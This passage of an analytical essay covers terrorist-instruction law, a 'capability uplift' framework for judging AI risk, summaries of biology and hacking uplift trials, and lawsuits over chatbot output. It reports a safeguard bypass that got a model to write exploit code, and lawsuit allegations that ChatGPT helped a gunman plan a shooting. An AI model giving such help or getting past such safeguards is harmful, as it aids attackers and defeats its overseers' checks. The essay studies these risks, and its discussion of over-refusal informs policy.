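Regulation (EU) 2021/784 covers the material itself, and its definition of terrorist content includes instructions of the kind described in Article 7. Once a national authority issues a removal order, a hosting service normally has one hour to remove the content or block it throughout the EU. The Regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, and requires authorities to assess the true purpose of publication. It applies to content available to the public, so it does not cover a private message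 containing the same instructions.

Britain goes further by making it a crime, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant had any terrorist aim. In *R v G* (2009), Britain's highest court narrowed the offense to information that by its nature is designed to give practical help to terrorists and that calls for an explanation. This excludes a railway timetable, which might help a bomber but needs no explanation.

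A defendant with a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty, and since 2019 the Act has specified that journalism and academic research qualify. If he produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The prisoner in *R v G* said he had collected bomb-making information to annoy the prison staff, and the court held that this was not a reasonable excuse. Curiosity is not on the Act's list, so many of the harmless readers who bought *Hit Man* would be at some risk if they owned a terrorist manual in Britain. Section 58 lets the police intervene before a plot exists, but it does so by making innocent people justify what they read.

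### A textbook, a thriller and a tailored answer

A university chemistry textbook explains why some compounds are unstable. Its publisher can be almost certain that someone among its many thousands of readers will misuse it. Such general knowledge about customers does not satisfy either branch of § 842(p), and a European prosecutor could not show a terrorist purpose. A student in Britain would not have to justify owning the book. Yet a capable reader who wanted to hurt people might learn more useful information from it than from an angry pamphlet calling for bombs.

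A thriller in which the villain builds a weapon is also legally safe in nearly every case. Luttig thought that a jury could almost never reasonably infer from a novel that its author wanted to help criminals, and the EU Regulation exempts art. The law tolerates such fiction partly because its test is whether there was a guilty purpose. But accurate instructions are just as useful in a fictional setting, and *Hit Man* advised its readers to search crime fiction for methods. Volokh considered an exception for criminal details that serve only to entertain, and decided that it would make novelists too cautious. A company choosing what its own model writes has an easier decision, because a scene can usually be just as frightening without a working procedure.

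Suppose a man tells a chemist that he is going to blow up his former workplace, and asks why the device he has built keeps failing. She politely answers in one sentence with a fact from a textbook. Under the second branch of § 842(p), she has committed a crime, even if she hopes he'll change his mind and no bomb ever goes off. She also clearly falls within Volokh's first exception. Article 7 is less certain to apply, because a grudge against an employer may not amount to terrorism and the prosecution would have to prove her purpose as well as her knowledge. National laws on complicity could still cover her if he carried out the attack.

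Her answer might also help him more than the whole textbook, because it solves the one problem that was stopping him. Luttig described the instructions in *Hit Man* as so thorough that it was "as if the instructor were literally present." But the book could not adapt to its reader, as McHugh points out, and Perry could not ask it what he had done wrong.

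## Capability uplift

In *Rice v. Paladin*, nobody had to work out whether James Perry would have failed without *Hit Man*. Capability uplift is an attempt to answer that kind of question for AI models. It is the difference between two probabilities:

> uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best other means)

If a burglar has a 50 percent chance of opening a safe with a model's help and a 45 percent chance after watching online videos, the uplift is 5 percentage points, not 50. The harm a company should expect from the model also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does:

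> expected added harm = uplift × number of people who try × damage per success

The invented figures below are for a model that helps a great deal with a petty fraud and hardly at all with a catastrophe.

| | Refund fraud | Engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 20% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with the model | 70% | 0.03% |
| Uplift | 50 points | 0.02 points |
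| People who try | 10,000 | 50 |
| Damage per success | $200 | $100 billion |
| Expected added harm | $1 million | $1 billion |

Although the uplift is 2,500 times larger for the fraud, the expected added harm is a thousand times larger for the epidemic. A company that ranked requests by uplift alone would therefore filter refund letters most strictly. The billion dollars is an average. On these figures, the model has about a 1 percent chance of causing an extra epidemic and otherwise adds no harm.

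The formula assumes the same number of people try with or without the model. If the model encourages people who would otherwise have given up, their whole chance of success counts toward the added harm, not just the difference.

### Topics, wording and test scores

A filter that blocks every mention of smallpox will stop a student from asking how the world eradicated it, even though the answer helps nobody make a weapon. A weapon-maker also needs help with topics no company would forbid, such as how to use a pipette or keep cells alive in a dish.

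In the formula, alarming wording bears on the number of people who try, not on how much the answer helps them. If a man writes that he wants to poison the whole city and then asks for a poem about it, his message is evidence that he might try something, but the poem gives him no capability.

Test scores alone don't show how much a model would help a novice. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. They would have to ask the right questions, notice when an answer was wrong, and carry out the correct procedure themselves.

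Some researchers use "uplift" differently. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines capability uplift as the ability of AI to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. That definition doesn't include a comparison with what people could do by other means, so a model could provide a lot of uplift under it but none in the sense used here.

### Trials with novices

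The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people at random and withhold it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this in a real laboratory with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together approximate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

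Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The measured uplift was slightly negative, though a gap that small could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from mild hindrance to more than double the success rate. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource.

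A common explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by checking the participants' notebooks and chat logs for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right pieces, of whom only 12 finished the task. The notebooks and logs showed that only 29 of the 56 had a plan that could have worked. Many of the others had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and a few had used the wrong method. The completion rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41 percent (12 of 29), so poor lab skills seem to explain less of the failure than the original count suggested.

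Choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and the models had often given bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic lab skills. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe in a novice's hands.

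Novices gained much more on tasks they could do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical troubleshooting questions, novices with models scored 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for novices without them and 22 percent for experts working without AI.

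The exception was a long virology problem for which the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. Novices without models did about as well on it as those with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the models' advantage, although some refusals and an error in the instructions make this result less reliable. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding the right source among thousands.

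*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of planning, by researchers mostly at Amazon. In the study, 527 people with a little relevant education planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The model gave instructions that experts rated as expert-level in all four fields, but the researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, it no longer crossed the study's thresholds on a retest.

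Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, or 10 percentage points for a probability of success. By this rule, the 0.02-point uplift for the epidemic in the table above would not count, even though it accounted for most of the expected harm. A better rule would require less uplift as the possible damage grows.

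*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a hacking trial commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute. The trial tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It mostly found no significant uplift in completing a whole attack, and almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the opening questions, perhaps partly because early success motivated them to continue. A model that has this effect on real criminals could increase the number who try as well as their chance of success.

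Half of the participants with AI in the hacking trial ran into refusals, whereas Hong and colleagues turned the classifiers off in their study. The hacking result therefore partly measures the effect of the safeguards.

### Expert judgment and proxy tests

Novices may be the wrong people to study. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and help outside their own field. Few specialists can spare eight weeks for a trial, so developers often ask them to probe and rate a model instead, which is known as expert red-teaming.

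Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a five-point scale that compares the model's help with what people could get from other sources. A 0 means the model provided nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means it provided rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such different scores, the average could easily depend on whom the company invited.

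Anthropic also paired biologists with AI specialists to design a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, so the model seems to have made up for much of the missing expertise, though there were only five teams. A defensive task like this lets researchers study uplift without asking anyone to plan an attack.

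The Virology Capabilities Test is a proxy test, which measures a skill that a weapon-maker would need. Anthropic runs it on its models and also tests whether they can design DNA orders that get past manufacturers' screening. Proxy tests are cheap enough to repeat on every new version of a model. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't teach someone the skill, but a high score shows only that uplift is possible. The best models now score so well that these tests can no longer rule much out.

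### What developers say about their models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. In effect, the benchmark for CB-2 is recruiting one of a few leading specialists. The CB-1 definition includes no explicit benchmark.

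Anthropic says it is hard to be certain whether a model has crossed CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had and applies the matching protections. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusions about that model. In June, Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and it thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

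Anthropic released its newest models in November. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable is available to anyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is available to approved organizations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's test results. Graders estimated that what teams did in 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 would have taken people 15 working days without it. The estimate for teams using Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

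Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have crossed the threshold. He also objects, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that an August rewording narrowed CB-2 to models that replace scarce experts. A model might make new weapons easier to develop by speeding up many ordinary tasks, and it isn't obvious that the new wording would cover that.

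OpenAI classes a model as "Critical", its top threshold for hacking, if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level goal. This threshold does not depend on what people could do by other means. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach it.

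An absolute threshold makes sense for a model this capable. If it can carry out the whole attack itself, a novice no longer has to understand its answers, and the gap between what the model can do and what the novice can do with it is much smaller. The hacking trial's finding that novices failed the harder attacks is therefore probably weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

### Uplift and the law

Uplift does not depend on anyone's intent or viewpoint. David Touretzky's copy of the bomb guide provided as much uplift as Sherman Austin's, and Volokh's biochemist would provide the same amount whatever she thought of the drug laws. A standard based on uplift suits an AI company, which can rarely establish a user's motives and shouldn't guess their politics.

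Whether information is available elsewhere matters much more for uplift than it does in the law on instructions. Section 842(p) has no exception for public information, though Volokh's requirement of substantial help would make availability relevant.

A company would also be wrong to ignore intent completely. Expected harm depends partly on how many people will try to cause it, which in a single conversation means the chance that this user will try. A user who has just announced a plan to blow up his workplace is far more likely to try than an anonymous student, so giving him the same answer carries far more expected harm.

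The formula, which has no term for offensiveness, also covers incitement, because a speech that urges people to attack increases the number who try without making any of them more capable.

### Which other means count?

The result of an uplift test depends heavily on what the testers compare the model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of biological planning that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, rather than with the internet. That is a sensible way to estimate what one more release adds, but it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 1 percentage point over the last one. After ten releases, the novice's chance is 10 percentage points higher than it was without AI, yet every developer can truthfully report that its own model added very little.

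Anthropic relied on a similar comparison in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic has proposed scoring such bypasses partly on how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools, including other AI models, already allow.

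Critics of uplift can fairly say that it lets a developer excuse providing almost anything already public. That is sometimes a valid defense, since refusing to repeat what every search engine shows on its first page protects nobody. But public information may still be out of reach in practice for someone who doesn't know that the relevant paper exists or which of its forty pages solves their problem. The fair comparison is with what that person would have managed without the model, which is why Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a search engine and a task instead of assuming that anything online was within reach.

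Developers could also report a model's uplift over both the best rival model and no AI at all. The rival is the right comparison for deciding whether to block a particular answer today. The comparison with no AI shows how much danger the industry has added in total, and a developer can't reduce that figure by citing what competitors' models already provide.

The complaint that uplift is difficult to measure is harder to answer. A trial would need roughly 80,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the epidemic uplift in the invented example, and nobody could ethically let them finish. Trial results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after their trial ended, and by then the companies had released newer models.

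Developers have responded by acting before they have proof. OpenAI treated an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could provide meaningful help. Anthropic does much the same with CB-1. This is reasonable when the possible damage is enormous, but it also burdens harmless users. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers nothing new but still trained a classifier to block it, and that classifier flags more innocent requests during routine coding.

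## Whether tests made for human speakers fit AI output

The law on incitement, threats and criminal instructions assumes that a person spoke with some state of mind, often to an audience. When a chatbot explains how to load a shotgun, it is unclear who has spoken or whose state of mind a court should examine, and usually the only reader is the person who asked. An uplift test avoids most of these problems because it measures how much the answer helps the reader. But courts have to work with existing law, and a company that borrows from it needs to know which parts fit AI output.

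### Is anyone speaking?

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, rules out each possible speaker:

- The model has no constitutional rights.
- Its developers built it to be able to say almost anything, so most of its answers concern subjects they have never thought about. They no more speak through it than parents speak through a child.
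- The user asks because he wants something he hasn't already thought of. The answer is no more his speech than a friend's reply would be.
- A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, neither is the company.

Salib worries that safety laws could be struck down if AI output counts as fully protected speech. A law that stops models from explaining how to make a nerve agent restricts their output, so it would then have to pass the strictest constitutional tests. He would still give AI output some protection, by treating it as something people listen to or as a tool they use to speak, like a loudspeaker. The government can regulate both more easily than speech itself.

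Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects AI output. They see some merit in treating the developer as a speaker, since a company that selects training data and corrects answers is a little like a publisher that hires reporters. But they admit that this reasoning may extend too far, because companies make many kinds of business decisions that influence what they say.

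Volokh and colleagues rely mainly on the rights of users. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda by mail, whether or not the foreign governments that produced it had any rights. Readers also have a protected interest in the works of Aristotle, even though he is long dead. People also use AI to write things of their own. Several appeals courts have protected the right to film the police in public, partly because a recording helps its maker speak later. Volokh and colleagues think the same reasoning covers a chatbot.

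Both articles accept that readers' interests count and disagree mainly about how much. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law against AI output that criticizes the government. The First Amendment surely forbids such a law, and Salib's approach could probably reach that result too. He proposes intermediate scrutiny as one of several weaker tests, and it normally requires the government to have a substantial purpose other than suppressing a message. A ban on criticism has no such purpose, and one would be hard to identify for a ban on insults. A ban on instructions for nerve agents would have a much better chance because its purpose is to prevent attacks. The difference between offense and danger would therefore matter to a court whichever article is right.

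### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. He became deeply attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds.

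In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." They had compared their chatbot characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing how the two were alike. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

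Conway left the defendants free to argue again, with more evidence, that chatbot output is speech, and she did not rule that it never is. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* objects that Florida obviously could not ban ChatGPT from producing criticism of its governor. That objection would defeat a rule that output is never speech, but it is weaker against Conway's refusal to decide the question early.

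Civil liberties groups supported an immediate appeal in two briefs, FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, which left the question open.

Other rulings have not settled whether AI output is speech. Mondaq's *Are AI chatbots protected by the First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia judge decided earlier the same month. She rejected a radio host's libel suit over a false answer from ChatGPT and applied the constitutional limits on libel, which suggests that the answer was speech. The 3D-printed gun ruling does not settle the question either, because it was about code that runs a machine, not sentences that a person reads.

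### The Florida State University suits

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student there. He has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), says that Ikner had talked to ChatGPT for months about loneliness, suicide, Hitler and earlier school shootings. It alleges that ChatGPT also:

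- identified guns from photographs he uploaded and explained how to operate them;
- told him when the student union was busiest, a period that included the time of the attack;
- discussed how many victims a school shooting usually needs to attract national news coverage;
- described, on the day of the attack, how the country would react to a shooting at the university and what would happen to the person who did it.

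Besides objecting to the answers, the complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking and should have built it to alert a human reviewer when a user's messages, taken together, pointed to an attack. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) lists the claims as negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

In a public reply quoted by Legal Reader, OpenAI said ChatGPT gave factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and did not encourage harm. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Reason takes a similar view, that the gunman's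 questions to ChatGPT did not obviously show murderous intent.

The point about public sources is an argument about uplift, and much of it is probably right. Any student can see when the union is crowded, and a gun's manual explains its controls. It is weaker for the shotgun, because the complaint alleges that Ikner asked how to load and operate it just before he got out of his car, when he had no time to look for a manual. (The shotgun then failed to fire, according to the complaint, and he used a handgun.)

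OpenAI also can't answer the claim that it should have alerted someone by pointing out that the information was public. Whether to call the police depends on how dangerous a user seems, not on how much the answers helped him. OpenAI has to rely instead on its argument that it could not have known. Hindsight does make the warning signs look clearer than they were, since many harmless people ask about guns, depression or famous shootings. But far fewer ask about all of them and then ask when their own university is busiest.

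A filter for offensive language would most likely have flagged the conversations about Hitler and race but missed the questions about the guns and the student union, which were more useful for an attack.

Joshi also expects OpenAI to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. She argues in her complaint that OpenAI creates ChatGPT's answers itself. This is a good response to a Section 230 defense, but it may make her free-speech argument harder, because a company that creates the answers looks more like a speaker. OpenAI has the opposite problem, since presenting the answers as its own expression makes it harder to claim that someone else provided them. In October 2026 Joshi told the court that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting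 Suit*. News outlets had reported no ruling on the dispute by early December.

Reese Gourley, a survivor, also filed a federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. The complaints in *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in the same federal court as Joshi's, also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida sued in June, in what NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes as the first such suit by a state against OpenAI. Florida accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. A federal judge returned that case to the state courts in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, but the decision was only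 about which court should hear it.

### Whose state of mind?

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes him as saying that "if that bot were a person," prosecutors would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder, because Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal.

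His comparison leaves out intent. A Florida jury can convict a helper only if he meant the crime to happen. A clerk at the student union who told Ikner when it was busiest would have committed no crime. A friend who gave the same answer after reading all of Ikner's messages for months would face more legal risk, but only because of what he knew and wanted. ChatGPT may have had the same information as the friend, but courts have no settled way to apply tests of knowledge and intent to a model.

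One substitute is the user's intent, which works well for judging the user. Someone who has a chatbot write a threat and then sends it is as guilty as if he had written it himself, provided he was at least reckless about how others would take it. But his intent does little to show whether the company did anything wrong, since a murderer's intent doesn't make the shop that sold him a map an accomplice. The intent a user reveals is more useful to a company deciding how its model should respond, as Volokh's exception for speakers who know their listener's plans suggests.

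A court could look instead at what the developer knew. OpenAI surely knows that some of its users are planning violence, but in *Taamneh* such general knowledge was not enough to make Twitter an accomplice. A plaintiff could reply that Twitter only carried other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT composes a new answer for each user. That makes the company look more like a participant, but it doesn't show that anyone there knew about a particular plan, since employees may never have read the messages. If only an employee's knowledge counts, a company can protect itself by not reviewing conversations, which the law should not encourage. The argument that the company knew is much stronger once staff have reviewed an account, as OpenAI's did months before the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

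Product liability avoids the problem because it depends on whether a product was defective, not on what its maker was thinking. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app." Garcia had alleged, for example, that the app did not check users' ages and that its characters imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway also allowed a negligence claim because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

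This division between design and ideas is harder to apply to the Florida State shooting. It fairly clearly puts a missing alarm for human reviewers under design and an explanation of how the news media cover shootings under ideas. But Joshi also says ChatGPT should have refused some questions, and training a model to refuse is both a design choice and a decision about what it will say.

Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* quotes the court's fear that liability would deter people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury, even "How to keep bees." It also reports that one tracker lists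 nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including one from a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung.

An AI company has more control over its product than the publisher of a mushroom guide. It can test its model on thousands of dangerous questions before release and correct it afterward, while the publisher can't correct copies it has already sold. It is therefore fair to expect more of the AI company. But the court's fear still applies, because a company may pay millions for one harmful answer and will hardly ever pay for a pointless refusal. Strict liability for every answer that contributed to an injury would push companies to make their models refuse ordinary questions about guns, drugs and medicine.

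Product liability has one clear advantage for separating offense from danger. A plaintiff normally has to show physical injury or property damage, so output that is merely offensive would not qualify.

### An audience of one

Hate-speech and incitement law is mostly about speech to the public. A chat usually has one reader, who asked for the text, so the reader has given the consent that mattered to Feinberg, and there is none of the public display that worried Waldron.

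American law especially protects what people read or watch in private. Volokh and colleagues cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which police found obscene films in a man's home. Georgia could have punished a shop for selling them, but the Supreme Court held that it could not punish him merely for having them at home. The Court later refused to extend this protection to child sexual abuse material because of the harm to the children. So even when someone views material alone and willingly, the law distinguishes between material that disgusts other people and material that injures them.

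A company therefore has a weak case for policing offensive text in a private chat between its model and an adult, unless something suggests the user will send the text to someone it would hurt, as with the two hundred messages to a former girlfriend.

Private chats can still be dangerous. Working instructions for a weapon can do harm even if only one person reads them, and privacy can make them more dangerous because nobody else can notice and call the police. A private conversation may also be a good setting for encouraging someone to violence, because a chatbot can respond to one lonely person's particular grievance every night for months, while a speaker at a rally has to address everyone at once. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner and fed his delusions. If a chatbot did persuade a user to attack someone, the small audience would be no defense.

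Everything changes again when software posts the output without anyone reading it first, as Grok's replies on X did.

| Text | In a private chat | Posted automatically |
|---|---|---|
| A vulgar insult to a politician | Offends nobody but the user, who asked for it | Offends people who did not ask |
| A claim that a minority are vermin | Reaches none of the minority | Tells them that they are unwelcome, and tells bigots that they have company |
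| A call to attack a building tonight | Dangerous if the user is inclined to act | Dangerous if any of thousands of readers is |
| Working instructions for a weapon | Dangerous | Dangerous to more people, though others can report it |

The first two rows change most. A company could reasonably let a model write a crude joke in a chat window but stop it from posting that joke under a stranger's photograph. The company has no similar reason to relax its rule on weapon instructions there.

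### A company's freedom to choose

The First Amendment allows a company to refuse to write rude limericks, and it may also protect that refusal against the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which Conway quotes in *Garcia*, the Supreme Court said that selecting other people's posts for a website can be "itself expressive," so the government needs special justification to interfere with it. If the same is true of a model's answers, Florida could not order Anthropic to make Claude write slurs, just as it could not order a newspaper to print them.

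The opposing argument is about scale. Volokh and colleagues expect AI programs to become some of the most important tools for speaking and finding information. Switching to another company helps a user who dislikes one company's rules only if the other's rules are different. If all the leading models refuse to write a protest flyer, their refusal affects far more people than one newspaper's decision not to print it. A few companies could then narrow political debate in a way no legislature would be allowed to.

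That is a good reason for companies to tolerate more offense than they might like, but not a good reason for a government to force them to, since officials would then be deciding which opinions every model must express. Having a variety of companies with different standards of politeness is a better protection. It does little harm, because people can choose between a polite model and one that swears.

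Letting companies set different rules doesn't work for dangerous requests. A man who wants help with a weapon needs only one company with lax rules, and the people he attacks have no say in which model he uses. Governments therefore have a much stronger case for setting a common minimum standard for dangerous help than for civility.

Even a rule aimed at danger can be too broad. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September 2026 Uthmeier asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Once a court orders a restriction, the company's freedom to choose no longer justifies it, and the First Amendment applies to the order. Barring minors from ChatGPT would also stop a 17-year-old from getting help with algebra, which is a lot to give up to prevent violence that very few teenagers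 are planning.

The precision of a company's rules may also affect its rights. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they tell an AI to remove whatever it classifies as "hateful." Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that situation than to one in which people had chosen the message. A company that has decided which insults its model may write, and why, can more plausibly claim the choice as its own than one that tells the model to avoid anything harmful.

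## How AI usage policies draw the lines

Most AI usage policies are short lists of forbidden activities. A company's engineers and reviewers work from the list when they build filters and decide whom to ban, so if it groups vulgarity with instructions for crime, they have little reason to treat the two differently.

### Six policies side by side

The table covers five American companies and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The first two rows describe policies in force in November 2026. The other four describe wording from mid-2025, when Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) collected the rules of eight AI companies for The Future of Free Speech. Those four policies may have changed since.

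| Policy | Insult and hate speech | Incitement and weapons help | One list for all? | Rules mostly turn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harassment and threats; no separate rule on hate speech | Violence, including hate-based violence; weapons | Yes | Intent: what the user is doing |
| Anthropic | Abuse has its own heading; hateful behavior shares one with inciting violence | Weapons have their own heading | Partly | Intent and likely effect |
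| Google | Insults and hate speech together | Incitement beside insults; terrorism and illegal goods under another heading | Partly | Subject matter and wording |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Harassment, among violations of law and other people's rights | Both under activities that risk death or injury | No | Likely effect |
| xAI | No hate-speech rule | Serious harm to human life; weapons of mass destruction | No | Likely effect |
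| DeepSeek | "Hateful," "offensive" or "vulgar" content | Promoting violence; instructions for crime | Yes | Wording |

OpenAI has the most mixed list of the American companies. Under the single heading "Protect people," it bans harassment, weapons development, real-money gambling and unsolicited safety testing. Anyone who breaks a rule may lose access or face "other penalties," and the policy doesn't rank the violations. The other companies also reserve a general right to cut off users who break their rules. A user therefore can't tell from any of these lists whether a cruel message would lead to one refused answer or the loss of his account.

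OpenAI's list of prohibited uses mentions hate only as a motive for violence. A racist leaflet that threatens nobody would break the policy only if it counted as harassment or intimidation. Under a separate document, the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should still refuse to write it. Refusing the request without banning the user is a sensible response to text that is vile but not dangerous, though OpenAI doesn't present this as a deliberate choice.

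Anthropic separates weapons from abuse, but in mid-2025 it also had a rule against inciting or promoting "violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior." That rule could cover both a demeaning stereotype and a call for a massacre. Meta's rules for Llama 4 separated offensiveness from danger most clearly, grouping incitement with weapons as risks to life and covering harassment elsewhere. In its terms, xAI simply warned users that its models might respond with "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence."

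None of the six lists uses uplift, the added ability to cause harm, as the test for what to prohibit. Under most of them, the same rule would prohibit both a fact anyone could find in a school textbook and the answer to a weapon-maker's last unsolved problem.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) used five levels:

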